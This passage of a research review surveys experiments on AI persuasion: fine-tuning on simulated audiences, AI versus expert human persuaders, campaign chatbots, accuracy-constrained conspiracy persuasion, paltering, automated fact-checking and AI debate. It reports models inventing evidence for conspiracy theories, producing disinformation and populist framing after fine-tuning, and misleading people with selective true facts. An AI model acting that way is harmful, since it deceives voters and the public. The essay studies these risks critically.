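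A communicator who wants the most persuasive prompt would therefore have to retest prompts on every new model. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy may change too. If GPT-5 makes fewer claims in response to the plain request, as earlier models did, its most persuasive setting could also be its more accurate one. This is only a guess, because the paper's main analysis doesn't cover the accuracy of claims.

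### Training on the choices of a simulated audience

The reward model in the British experiments chose among replies that the chatbot had already drafted. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead changed the writing itself by training two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. In all three tasks, each prompt included an instruction to stay faithful to the source.

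GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 characters based on short biographies, such as one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two versions of a text, wrote down some thoughts and chose the product, candidate or post it preferred.

The researchers used these reactions in two ways. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model writes two versions and its reasoning for each. The researchers train the model on the version that most characters prefer (the winner) and discard the other. Training makes the winner more probable by minimizing −log *p*(winner | source), where *p* is the probability that the model writes that version given the source text.

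*Text feedback* keeps this step and also trains the model to predict what each of the 20 characters wrote, which adds a term, −log *p*(comment | source, both versions), for every comment. Comments can show which sentence in a sales pitch worked, whereas a vote applies to the whole pitch.

The researchers then compared each trained model with its untrained version on 1,024 new source texts per task. A win rate of 50% would be a tie. Llama's best win rates were 56.3% in sales and 54.9% in elections. Qwen reached 57.5% on social media but only 50.5% in sales.

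GPT-4o checked the same texts for five problems. The table gives the percentage of texts it flagged, averaged over three runs, with the relative change in brackets.

| Problem | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 (+57.1%) | 1.27 (+39.6%) |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 (+5.7%) | 2.60 (+14.0%) |
| Populist language in elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 (+12.5%) | 29.87 (+11.9%) |
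| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 (+6.2%) | 24.97 (+8.5%) |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 (+22.3%) | 7.23 (+26.8%) |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 (+26.2%) | 6.41 (+26.2%) |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 (+5.6%) | 1.86 (+16.3%) |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 (+26.5%) | 1.37 (+39.8%) |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 (+139.2%) | 4.79 (+188.6%) |
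| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 (−14.7%) | 5.53 (−28.9%) |

The abstract reports only relative changes, which sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. In elections, "22.3% more disinformation" means that the share of Qwen's speeches containing disinformation rose from 5.70% to 6.97%, or about 13 more speeches out of 1,024. The 188.6% increase on social media is about 32 more posts.

The abstract also pairs results from different trained models. The 4.9% gain in vote share comes from Llama, while the 22.3% figure for disinformation comes from Qwen. Both sales figures come from Llama, but from versions trained with different methods. Neither pair therefore shows the tradeoff within a single trained model.

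"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. GPT-4o flagged any number or quantitative claim that did not appear in the source text. It reasonably flagged one trained model's claim that a bombing had killed 80 people, when the article had reported at least 78. But the check would also flag a correct statistic from another source, and it would miss a lie without numbers.

On social media, by contrast, Llama's rate of disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% after training with text feedback, even though the simulated readers preferred its new posts. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. The trained models won by similar or larger margins, but election disinformation did not rise on average. As in the British experiments, a model can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate.

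Populist language rose more consistently, increasing for both models, with both training methods and with both audiences. The researchers checked for phrases such as "fight for the people", which they consider a problem because such language sets "us" against "them". In one example, the untrained model called a candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution", while the trained models wrote of "the radical progressive left's assault" on the Constitution. A model trained this way would probably keep the accusation in the bus campaigner's letter.

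The experiment cannot show how much of this comes from competing for approval, because El and Zou compared the trained models only with untrained ones. Fine-tuning of any kind might make a model less likely to follow the instruction to stay faithful. Testing a version trained on randomly chosen texts would have shown how large that effect is.

Their only test on people used Llama's sales pitches. They showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People preferred the pitch from the model trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% it got with the simulated customers. The significance test treats all 925 choices as independent although each person made about 24, so the result is less certain than its p-value of 0.00016 suggests. The result still supports using simulated customers to train a sales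 writer. They didn't test the speeches or posts on people, so the experiment doesn't show whether real voters would share the simulated voters' preference for populist language.

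## AI persuaders against human experts and in everyday use

Campaigns and charities already employ skilled persuaders, so a persuasive chatbot changes little for them unless it is more persuasive than those people or costs much less. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how persuasive six AI models and human persuaders were in live text conversations.

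### The contest

The team, based mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten positions on British policy by text with a human or an AI, without being told which. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political. These three experiments measured attitudes the same way as the team's earlier ones. The typical persuasive conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. The team told the AI to supply information, the instruction that had worked best in its earlier research.

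The researchers gave most of the human persuaders time to prepare and a financial incentive to do well. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which issues to argue, and every other group used the same ones. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The tournament winners were among the best of 1,154 online workers in a four-round competition. In each of these groups, the top four persuaders won between £250 and £1,000. Debaters and tournament winners also earned about £8 extra per conversation, depending on how their results compared with the AI's.

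| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, about 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

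The AI's 4.6-point lead over the debaters comes from pooling its results across three experiments. In the debaters' experiment alone, the lead was 6.0 points. No individual layperson or debater had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human.

### Speed and length

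To try to close the gap, the researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool, which showed how much each of their past conversations had persuaded the other person and what the AI would have written at any point. The debaters then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

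Making the AI write shorter, slower replies worked better. In the first experiment, the debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to the number of fact-checkable claims it makes per conversation. The limits cut that number from about 37 to 12, and the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion across 13 human and AI conditions. But the coaching results imply that even the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and was only about as persuasive. Either extra claims matter less than the overall pattern suggests,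 or the debaters did something else well.

The tie also suggests that AI's advantage should not extend to campaign letters. A letter has a fixed length, and its readers don't wait for the next paragraph, so writing it faster doesn't make it more persuasive. This fits the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, in which AI did better against humans in conversations than in single messages.

### Asking for money

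In the fourth experiment, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000 for that charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, a strategy that had worked in earlier research.

People who talked with Claude gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and people who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective. That multiple is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the 14.7 pence difference is clear. More people donated after talking with Claude, and those who donated gave more.

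Giving away part of a £1 windfall is an easy decision. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much they would donate to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 or with another participant acting as an adviser, and neither kind of advice changed what people chose. The task differed in more than the stakes, since an adviser need not push for a donation. With about 150 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

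### Whether people notice false claims

The experiments suggest that audiences can't tell when a persuader is making things up. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Audiences therefore probably won't punish inaccuracy, which leaves communicators who want to persuade with less reason to stay accurate.

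The chat software made it difficult to check claims because it blocked copying and pasting and ended any conversation in which one side was inactive for four minutes. A voter at home could look up a surprising figure, though few people probably do so during a chat.

In the newer experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, whereas in the British experiments of 2025, an extra false claim was associated with almost no gain in persuasion. Neither set of experiments randomized accuracy, so it remains unclear which pattern is right. Under either pattern, a chatbot that replaced its false claims with true ones should be no less persuasive. If the newer pattern is right, a chatbot that dropped its false claims without replacing them would be somewhat less persuasive.

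Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. Since the audience doesn't detect the difference, Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend on the people who build and deploy the AI.

### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026 the team surveyed participants again. Of the 4,055 people in the attitude experiments, 2,782 responded, five to ten months after their conversations. In the conversations this survey covered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up by publishing a plan for it in advance.

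About a seventh of the AI's effect remained after ten months. In their earlier experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% remained after one month, so much of the loss seems to come early, although the models and issues differed. The remaining effect also suggests that people had not merely told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since they would have had little reason to do so again so much later.

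A campaign could respond to this decay by talking to people just before they vote. The decay matters even less to a charity. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about a £1 bonus, but the charity had already received the first donations.

### Experiments around real elections

Opinions about well-known politicians seem harder to move than opinions about policies. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe experiments that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025. Before the 2024 American presidential election, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the chatbot to be respectful and factual and to tailor its arguments to each person's stated preferences.

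Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about two to three points on a 0–100 scale, and roughly a third of that increase remained a month later. The chatbots moved opponents more than supporters. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Harris after about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot.

Effects were larger elsewhere. According to Brewminate, a website that cites *Nature*'s news coverage, the average shift in Canada and Poland was about ten points. The effect also reached double digits in Massachusetts, where the chatbots argued about a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Most Americans had probably settled their view of Trump long before 2024, while few had thought much about psychedelics policy. The campaigner's bus measure is like the psychedelics measure in this respect, so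 a persuasive AI can shift opinions on it more.

The chatbots were instructed to stay factual, and most of their claims were accurate. But Vargiu and Nai report that chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims, across countries and models. A developer could therefore use the same instruction for every campaign's chatbot and still give one side's voters less accurate information.

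These experiments took place around real elections, but the conversations were artificial. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to a press summary of the research (Nature Asia, 2025).

### Persuasion in everyday use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied chatbot use over a longer period. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

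Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

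The covert chatbot's small effect over eight weeks most likely arose because people encountered few of its arguments, though they may also have paid less attention to arguments they had not asked for. The chatbot had to wait for the topic to arise, and people may seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. Jakesch and colleagues had everyone write about the topic on which their writing assistants were slanted. Those assistants shifted attitudes by about 0.2 standard deviations in one session, and most users missed the slant. The eight-week study therefore doesn't show that covert persuasion is weak when people are exposed to it.

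*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) more directly separates the effect of persuasion from that of ordinary answers. Telling a model to argue for a side sharply increased its effect on people's views. Conversations in which the models only gave information had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had considered meaningful. Instructions to persuade therefore seem to matter more than talking with an AI about politics.

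### When people distrust the chatbot

Participants in most of these experiments had little reason to think that the AI favoured the other party, but in real campaigns opponents can give people a reason to think so. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that trade deficits shrink national wealth. Before the conversation, some read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party's sources. The strongest version of this message added a photograph of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a politician from that party.

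Without a warning, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a 0–4 scale. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86, so the warning reduced the chatbot's effect by 28%. The share of people who reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. The true reduction may be somewhat larger than 28% because the researchers chose people who had just expressed the belief, and some of them would probably have given a milder answer the second time even without a conversation.

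People who had read the strongest warning wrote more to the chatbot and argued back more. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes the reverse pattern in experiments on everyday opinions, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they came from a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued less, because they thought it could not change its mind. They were also persuaded more.

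These findings suggest that a campaign's own chatbot would be less persuasive than a general-purpose assistant that people regard as neutral. But distrust doesn't eliminate persuasion, since ChatGPT kept almost three-quarters of its measured effect after a warning designed to discredit it.

### Reaching people who did not sign up

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that persuasion in experiments doesn't carry over to real politics, because participants have already volunteered their attention. The American midterm elections of November 2026 offered a test of this. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that a growing number of campaigns used chatbots to text voters, including the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who is "personally pretty against AI". The chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, and some try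 to change voters' minds.

Tadepalli cites one campaign in which only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. Even if each of them had moved by 12.9 points, the average shift among everyone the campaign texted would have been about 0.2 points. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% talked with the chatbot for an hour or more.

Tadepalli's other evidence from the midterms is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that. Polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points, whereas a late swing to Republicans caused by the advertisements would have made the polls overestimate Democrats. However, this evidence concerns advertisements rather than conversations, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements.

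Human campaigners also struggle to get attention, so a communicator will care about the cost of each person persuaded. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks*, combined two survey experiments with a simulation that accounts for both reaching voters and convincing them. Simon reports their estimate as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for AI, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A saving of a quarter to a half would interest any campaign but would not transform elections.

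Communicators can also look for people who are willing to talk. For a political campaign, these are likely to be mostly its own supporters, whom Lin and colleagues' chatbots moved least. If the messages do move supporters while opponents ignore them, issue polarization rises, as with the bus letter that moved only supporters.

Repeated contact might offset the decay, but there is little evidence for this. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the question to future research, and the eight-week experiment tested only covert arguments. A better test would offer people several openly persuasive conversations over some months and record both who came back and how much their views changed.

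When only about 1.7% of people reply, the laboratory figures greatly overstate how much a chatbot could persuade the average voter who receives a text. They are a better guide when the audience has already joined the conversation, as when a patient writes to a clinic or a donor opens a charity's chat window. The health official or fundraiser then has less need to compete for attention, and the patient or donor is unlikely to notice if some of the facts are wrong.

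## A persuader told to use only accurate claims

Telling a chatbot to be accurate should make it only slightly less persuasive when the facts favour its side, and reduce its persuasiveness more when they don't. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested such an instruction on conspiracy theories, where most of the facts favour one side.

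Their four experiments involved 3,996 American adults. Each person described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75 and randomly assigned each to an AI that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. People sent four or five messages on average, then rated their belief again. The theories included claims that the moon landing was faked and that 9/11 was an inside job. An automated fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

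The experiments had no control group, so the effects are changes from before the conversation to after it. The missing control group probably matters little, because earlier studies of this kind found almost no change among people who talked with an AI about something else.

### Without an accuracy constraint

The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. In both, the prompt allowed the AI to invent evidence. The third used the standard version with an instruction to be accurate.

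| Version of GPT-4o | People | Change in belief, AI arguing for the theory | Change in belief, AI arguing against | False claims, arguing for | False claims, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, may invent evidence | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard, may invent evidence | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

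In the first two experiments, the AI was about as good at spreading a conspiracy theory as at countering one. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference, and the standard model still argued for the theory in 97% of conversations. People rated the AI that argued for the theory more informative and less adversarial, perhaps because it agreed with something they already half believed.

Large changes were more common, however, when the AI argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when it argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favor. The AI convinced many people that a theory might have some merit, and convinced a smaller number to abandon one almost completely.

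Corrections also worked. Everyone who had heard the case for a theory then had a second conversation, in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief ended up 5.8 points below where it started. But the correction came within minutes and covered everything the first chatbot had made up, which a campaign's audience could rarely expect.

### With an accuracy constraint

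In the third experiment, the researchers withdrew the model's permission to invent evidence. They told it to be persuasive, but said it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments". Its arguments for the theory now raised belief by 4.6 points, almost two-thirds less than before, while its arguments against the theory worked about as well as they had.

The comparison with the second experiment is not randomized, because Costello and colleagues recruited the two groups separately. The groups' average ages were 48 and 59. The researchers also began asking for accuracy and stopped permitting lies at the same time, so the drop combines the effects of both changes. The effect of a model told only to persuade, with no mention of truth, might have fallen somewhere in between. The gap between 4.6 and 11.0 points is firmer evidence, because people were randomly assigned to the side they heard.

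The instruction reduced false claims but did not eliminate them. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports that newer models also add unsupported claims when summarizing a document they have been given. In an October 2026 test, the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI did so in between 6.5% and 19.2% of their summaries.

### Refusals and weaker arguments

The constraint reduced the AI's effect partly because, in 14.8% of conversations, the model did not argue for the theory at all. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points on average in these conversations. The researchers read 60 of them and found that the model had often started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory.

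In the other 85.2%, the model argued for the theory, but less effectively. For the overall average to be 4.6, belief must have risen by about 7.8 points in these conversations, since 0.852 × 7.8 − 0.148 × 14.4 is roughly 4.5. So weaker arguments account for about four of the 7.3 points lost since the second experiment, and refusals for about three. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to refusals, but judging by their own figures, weaker arguments probably mattered at least as much.

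The split is approximate because the researchers identified refusals with an automated judge, taken from *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), that agreed with human coders 84% of the time. They also applied the judge only to the model's first substantive reply, so a model that argued for the theory at first and later gave up would count as a weak persuader rather than as a refusal.

A communicator can get around a refusal by trying another model, but a weak argument is harder to fix because the theory may have little true evidence in its favour. The conversations contained about 12 relevant claims each with or without the constraint, so the model seems to have replaced false claims with true ones instead of making fewer claims. The results of Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that such a replacement should not make a chatbot less persuasive, but their chatbots argued about policies, where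 a persuader has more true claims to choose from.

### How well automated fact-checkers work

These results depend on an automated fact-checker much like the one in the British experiments. It discarded opinions and vague statements, marked which claims supported the AI's side, and used Perplexity's Sonar Pro model to rate the claims' accuracy out of 100. Costello and colleagues counted claims rated below 40 as false, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims rated above 50 as accurate, so the two studies' percentages are not directly comparable.

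*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) compared Sonar Pro with three professional fact-checkers on 207 news articles. The model's ratings correlated at 0.69 with those of individual professionals, slightly higher than the 0.62 correlation among the professionals themselves. Its correlation with the professionals' average was 0.79, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.62 because an average is less noisy than one person's rating.

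The model was much better on easy cases. When the professionals all agreed, it had a 97% chance of scoring a true article above one that was not true, compared with 79% when they disagreed. The test also used news articles rather than chatbot claims, although the different checker that Hackenburg and colleagues used did about as well on chatbot messages.

Human judgment is an imperfect standard. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), annotators agreed on whether evidence supported a claim only 72% of the time. Their agreement was modest after correcting for chance, with a kappa of 0.30 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

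Checkers also do best on claims that someone has already checked. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 to rate more than 6,000 claims on the six-point scale used by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization. Standard models scored between 0.1 and 0.3 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and web search helped only moderately. GPT-4o reached 0.90 when the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, but the summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, so the model mostly had to find the right summary and copy its verdict. A checker would find no such verdict for a claim about bus routes in one county.

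Evidence on newer models is mixed. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash flagged all 46 claims that one human annotator had judged unsupported, with few false alarms. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, caught 92% of the claims that PolitiFact had rated false or mostly false at the main threshold, but recognized only 52% of those rated true or mostly true. A developer who used such a checker to enforce accuracy would delete many true claims along with the false ones.

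### Paltering

Even a perfect check of individual claims would miss paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. An AI arguing that the government controls people's behaviour with "chemtrails" from aircraft could point out that the US Army released a chemical over St. Louis in the 1950s, that several states pay for cloud seeding, and that scientists have proposed spraying particles to cool the planet. All three are true, but none is evidence that the trails behind airliners are anything but condensed water.

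A persuader can lead someone to a false conclusion using only true facts, by choosing which ones to mention. Suppose there are ten independent facts about a theory, three in favour and seven against. Each fact in favour doubles the odds that the theory is true, and each fact against halves them. Someone who starts at even odds and hears all ten should end at odds of 1 to 16, a probability of about 6%. If they hear only the three in favour and take them for a fair sample, they end at 8 to 1, or about 89%.

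The experiments are consistent with this. Costello and colleagues found that even in the quarter of each experiment's conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for the theory raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. The second figure is almost the same as that experiment's average for all conversations. But these results don't prove that false claims added nothing, because the researchers did not assign accuracy at random within an experiment, and the most accurate conversations may have been about theories with more true evidence behind them.

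Automated checkers treat selective statements inconsistently. In Lin and colleagues' election study, a chatbot told a voter that Trump had pledged not to cut Social Security or Medicare. The checker flagged the omission of his earlier openness to cuts but still scored the statement 75 out of 100. It gave 95 to a paragraph about a tax on unrealized capital gains, even though it labeled the paragraph biased, and gave 0 to another for being "heavily biased towards promoting Kamala Harris".

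Other research points to the same weakness. *RCMN* (2026) found that models can often identify what a misleading message is meant to make readers think, but are much less reliable at explaining how it misleads when the cause is missing information or a changed context. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gave AI judges a separate verdict for claims that are literally true but selective, and found that the judges used it too rarely.

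Splitting a text into claims is part of the problem. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal fact-checking methods, found no criterion that guarantees that splitting a text preserves its truth. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) built a test from retellings of books and television episodes in which each claim is correct but the story as a whole is wrong. To catch paltering, a checker would have to work out what a reader is likely to conclude from the whole message and then check that conclusion. This is feasible for chemtrails, because the conclusion is a factual claim known to be false.

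### Four newer models

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people each talked with one of four models that were among the most advanced at the time. The researchers left the developers' safeguards in place but again allowed the models to invent evidence. The table covers the conversations in which the AI was supposed to argue for the theory.

| Model | Argued for the theory | False claims | Change in belief |
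|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 refused outright in 15.6% of conversations and argued against the theory in 62.5%, so people who talked with it believed the theory less afterward. The other three models promoted conspiracy theories more effectively than GPT-4o had. When told to argue against a theory, they lowered belief by 17.1 to 25.3 points.

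Claude made the fewest false claims of the three models and had the largest effect. Three models provide only weak evidence, but the result fits the view that a chatbot's persuasiveness doesn't come from lying. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, who worked on this study, said of two earlier studies, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth".

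In the third experiment, the instruction to be accurate was part of the prompt, and a communicator who wants to mislead people would leave it out. GPT-5.2, by contrast, stayed accurate even when the prompt invited it to lie. Only the developer can build in that kind of constraint, and at the time three of the four developers had not done so. A built-in constraint can also frustrate honest users, since a novelist or a teacher may have good reasons to ask for the best case for a conspiracy theory.

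### What people would post

The fourth experiment also measured whether people would pass on what they had heard. Before and after the conversation, each person wrote a mock social media post about the theory and rated how likely they were to share it. Five language models scored which side each post took, and they agreed with one researcher about the side in 87% of a sample of 150 posts.

When the persuader argued against the theory, the share of people who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish a post opposing it rose by 22.2. When the persuader argued for the theory, the share who would publish a supporting post rose by only 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, and each of these gains could be due to chance. With GPT-5.2, that share fell by 20.8 points.

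Costello and colleagues calculate that arguing against a theory had 28 times as large an effect as arguing for one. That figure includes the conversations in which GPT-5.2 argued against its assigned side. When the models followed their instructions, the effect was about three times as large, which is a better measure of how people respond to the arguments.

The two kinds of conversation changed belief by similar amounts, so belief does not explain the difference. Even among people whose belief had not moved toward the AI's side, arguing against the theory changed what they would post more than arguing for it did. The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, since sharing something false can damage their reputation. A campaign that relies on supporters to spread its message may therefore gain less from false claims than surveys of private opinion suggest.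 This conclusion is tentative because nobody actually posted anything.

### Policy disputes

The constraint affected the two sides so differently because one of them was nearly always wrong. In a policy dispute, both sides usually have true facts to work with, so the constraint should limit each of them less. The Massachusetts experiment on legalizing psychedelics supports this. Lin and colleagues told the chatbots to be as persuasive as possible and did not ask for accuracy, yet the median accuracy score was 90 out of 100. The two sides' scores differed by only about one point, which could be chance. An accuracy constraint would therefore have removed little from either side's arguments.

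Elections are a harder case, because the chatbots for right-leaning candidates were less accurate even though they were told to stay factual. Their claims scored 22.5 points lower on average in the American presidential experiment, about two points lower in Canada and about six in Poland. An effective constraint would have affected Trump's chatbot most, and his campaign would have wanted to know whether the fact-checker was fair.

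The evidence on fairness is incomplete. Lin and colleagues showed 80 of the checker's verdicts to 801 Democrats and Republicans, and on average the group agreed with every one. But the participants saw each verdict before judging it, which may have influenced them. DeVerna and colleagues found that when models fact-check with web search, the sources they cite lean strongly liberal. That gives conservatives a reason to distrust the verdicts, though it doesn't make the verdicts wrong.

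For some policy questions, expert agreement can serve as a standard for accuracy. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison told ChatGPT to argue for the economists' consensus without fabricating evidence or deceiving people. But they let ChatGPT decide what the consensus was. They also didn't test a version without these constraints, so their experiment can't show how the constraints affected ChatGPT's persuasiveness.

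A model could also satisfy an accuracy constraint by avoiding facts. In the Canadian experiment, some chatbots had instructions to use no facts or evidence. Among people who talked with an ordinary chatbot that supported Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, the share who said they would vote for him rose by 7.2 percentage points. The rise was only 2.5 points among people whose pro-Poilievre chatbot avoided facts. The factual claims that these chatbots still made were less accurate than those of the ordinary chatbots. A communicator therefore has little to gain from avoiding facts, at least in conversations.

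The accuracy constraint would make less difference to the campaigner's bus letter than it did to arguments about conspiracy theories. Suppose the letter correctly says that the county cut 12 bus routes but omits that it merged them into fewer lines with more frequent service. The claim would pass a fact-check and still mislead voters. A fact-checker also can't determine whether better buses are worth a higher sales tax, because that depends partly on what people value. And the accusation that opponents don't care how the elderly get to a doctor might never be checked, because a system like the one Costello and colleagues used could discard it as an opinion.

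## AI debaters arguing before a judge

The case for letting an AI persuade as hard as it can, provided an equally able opponent answers it, is that each side then has a reason to bring out what the other omits. For example, a competent opponent of the bus measure would tell voters about the merged routes that the campaigner's letter left out.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having AI systems debate before a judge so that people could supervise systems that know more than they do. The argument's premises are that a false claim is easier to refute than to defend, that the judge hears both cases, and that the two sides are about equally skilled.

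### How a debate works

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a design that later studies have adapted:

1. The researchers take a question about a science-fiction story, with one correct answer and one plausible wrong answer.
2. Two copies of the same AI model read the story. The researchers assign one answer to each.
3. The copies argue for three rounds. In each round, both write up to 150 words at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds. They can quote the story, and software marks which quotations are genuine.
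4. A judge who has not read the story reads the debate and picks an answer.

For comparison, other judges heard from a single AI adviser, which argued for an assigned answer and responded to questions. The assigned answer was wrong half the time. The adviser could write 300 words per round, so these judges read about as much in total as the judges of debates.

| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
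|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers also made the AIs more persuasive by generating up to 32 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Hackenburg and colleagues chose chatbot replies in much the same way. With AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive single advisers led to less accurate ones. Choosing the most persuasive arguments can therefore inform or mislead a listener, depending on whether someone argues the other side.

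The human judges' mistakes help to explain this. When a single adviser misled them, it was usually because the adviser had quoted selectively and the judges had failed to draw out the passages that proved it wrong. Such selective quoting is paltering, which checks on individual claims tend to miss. In a debate, the opponent can quote the passages that were left out.

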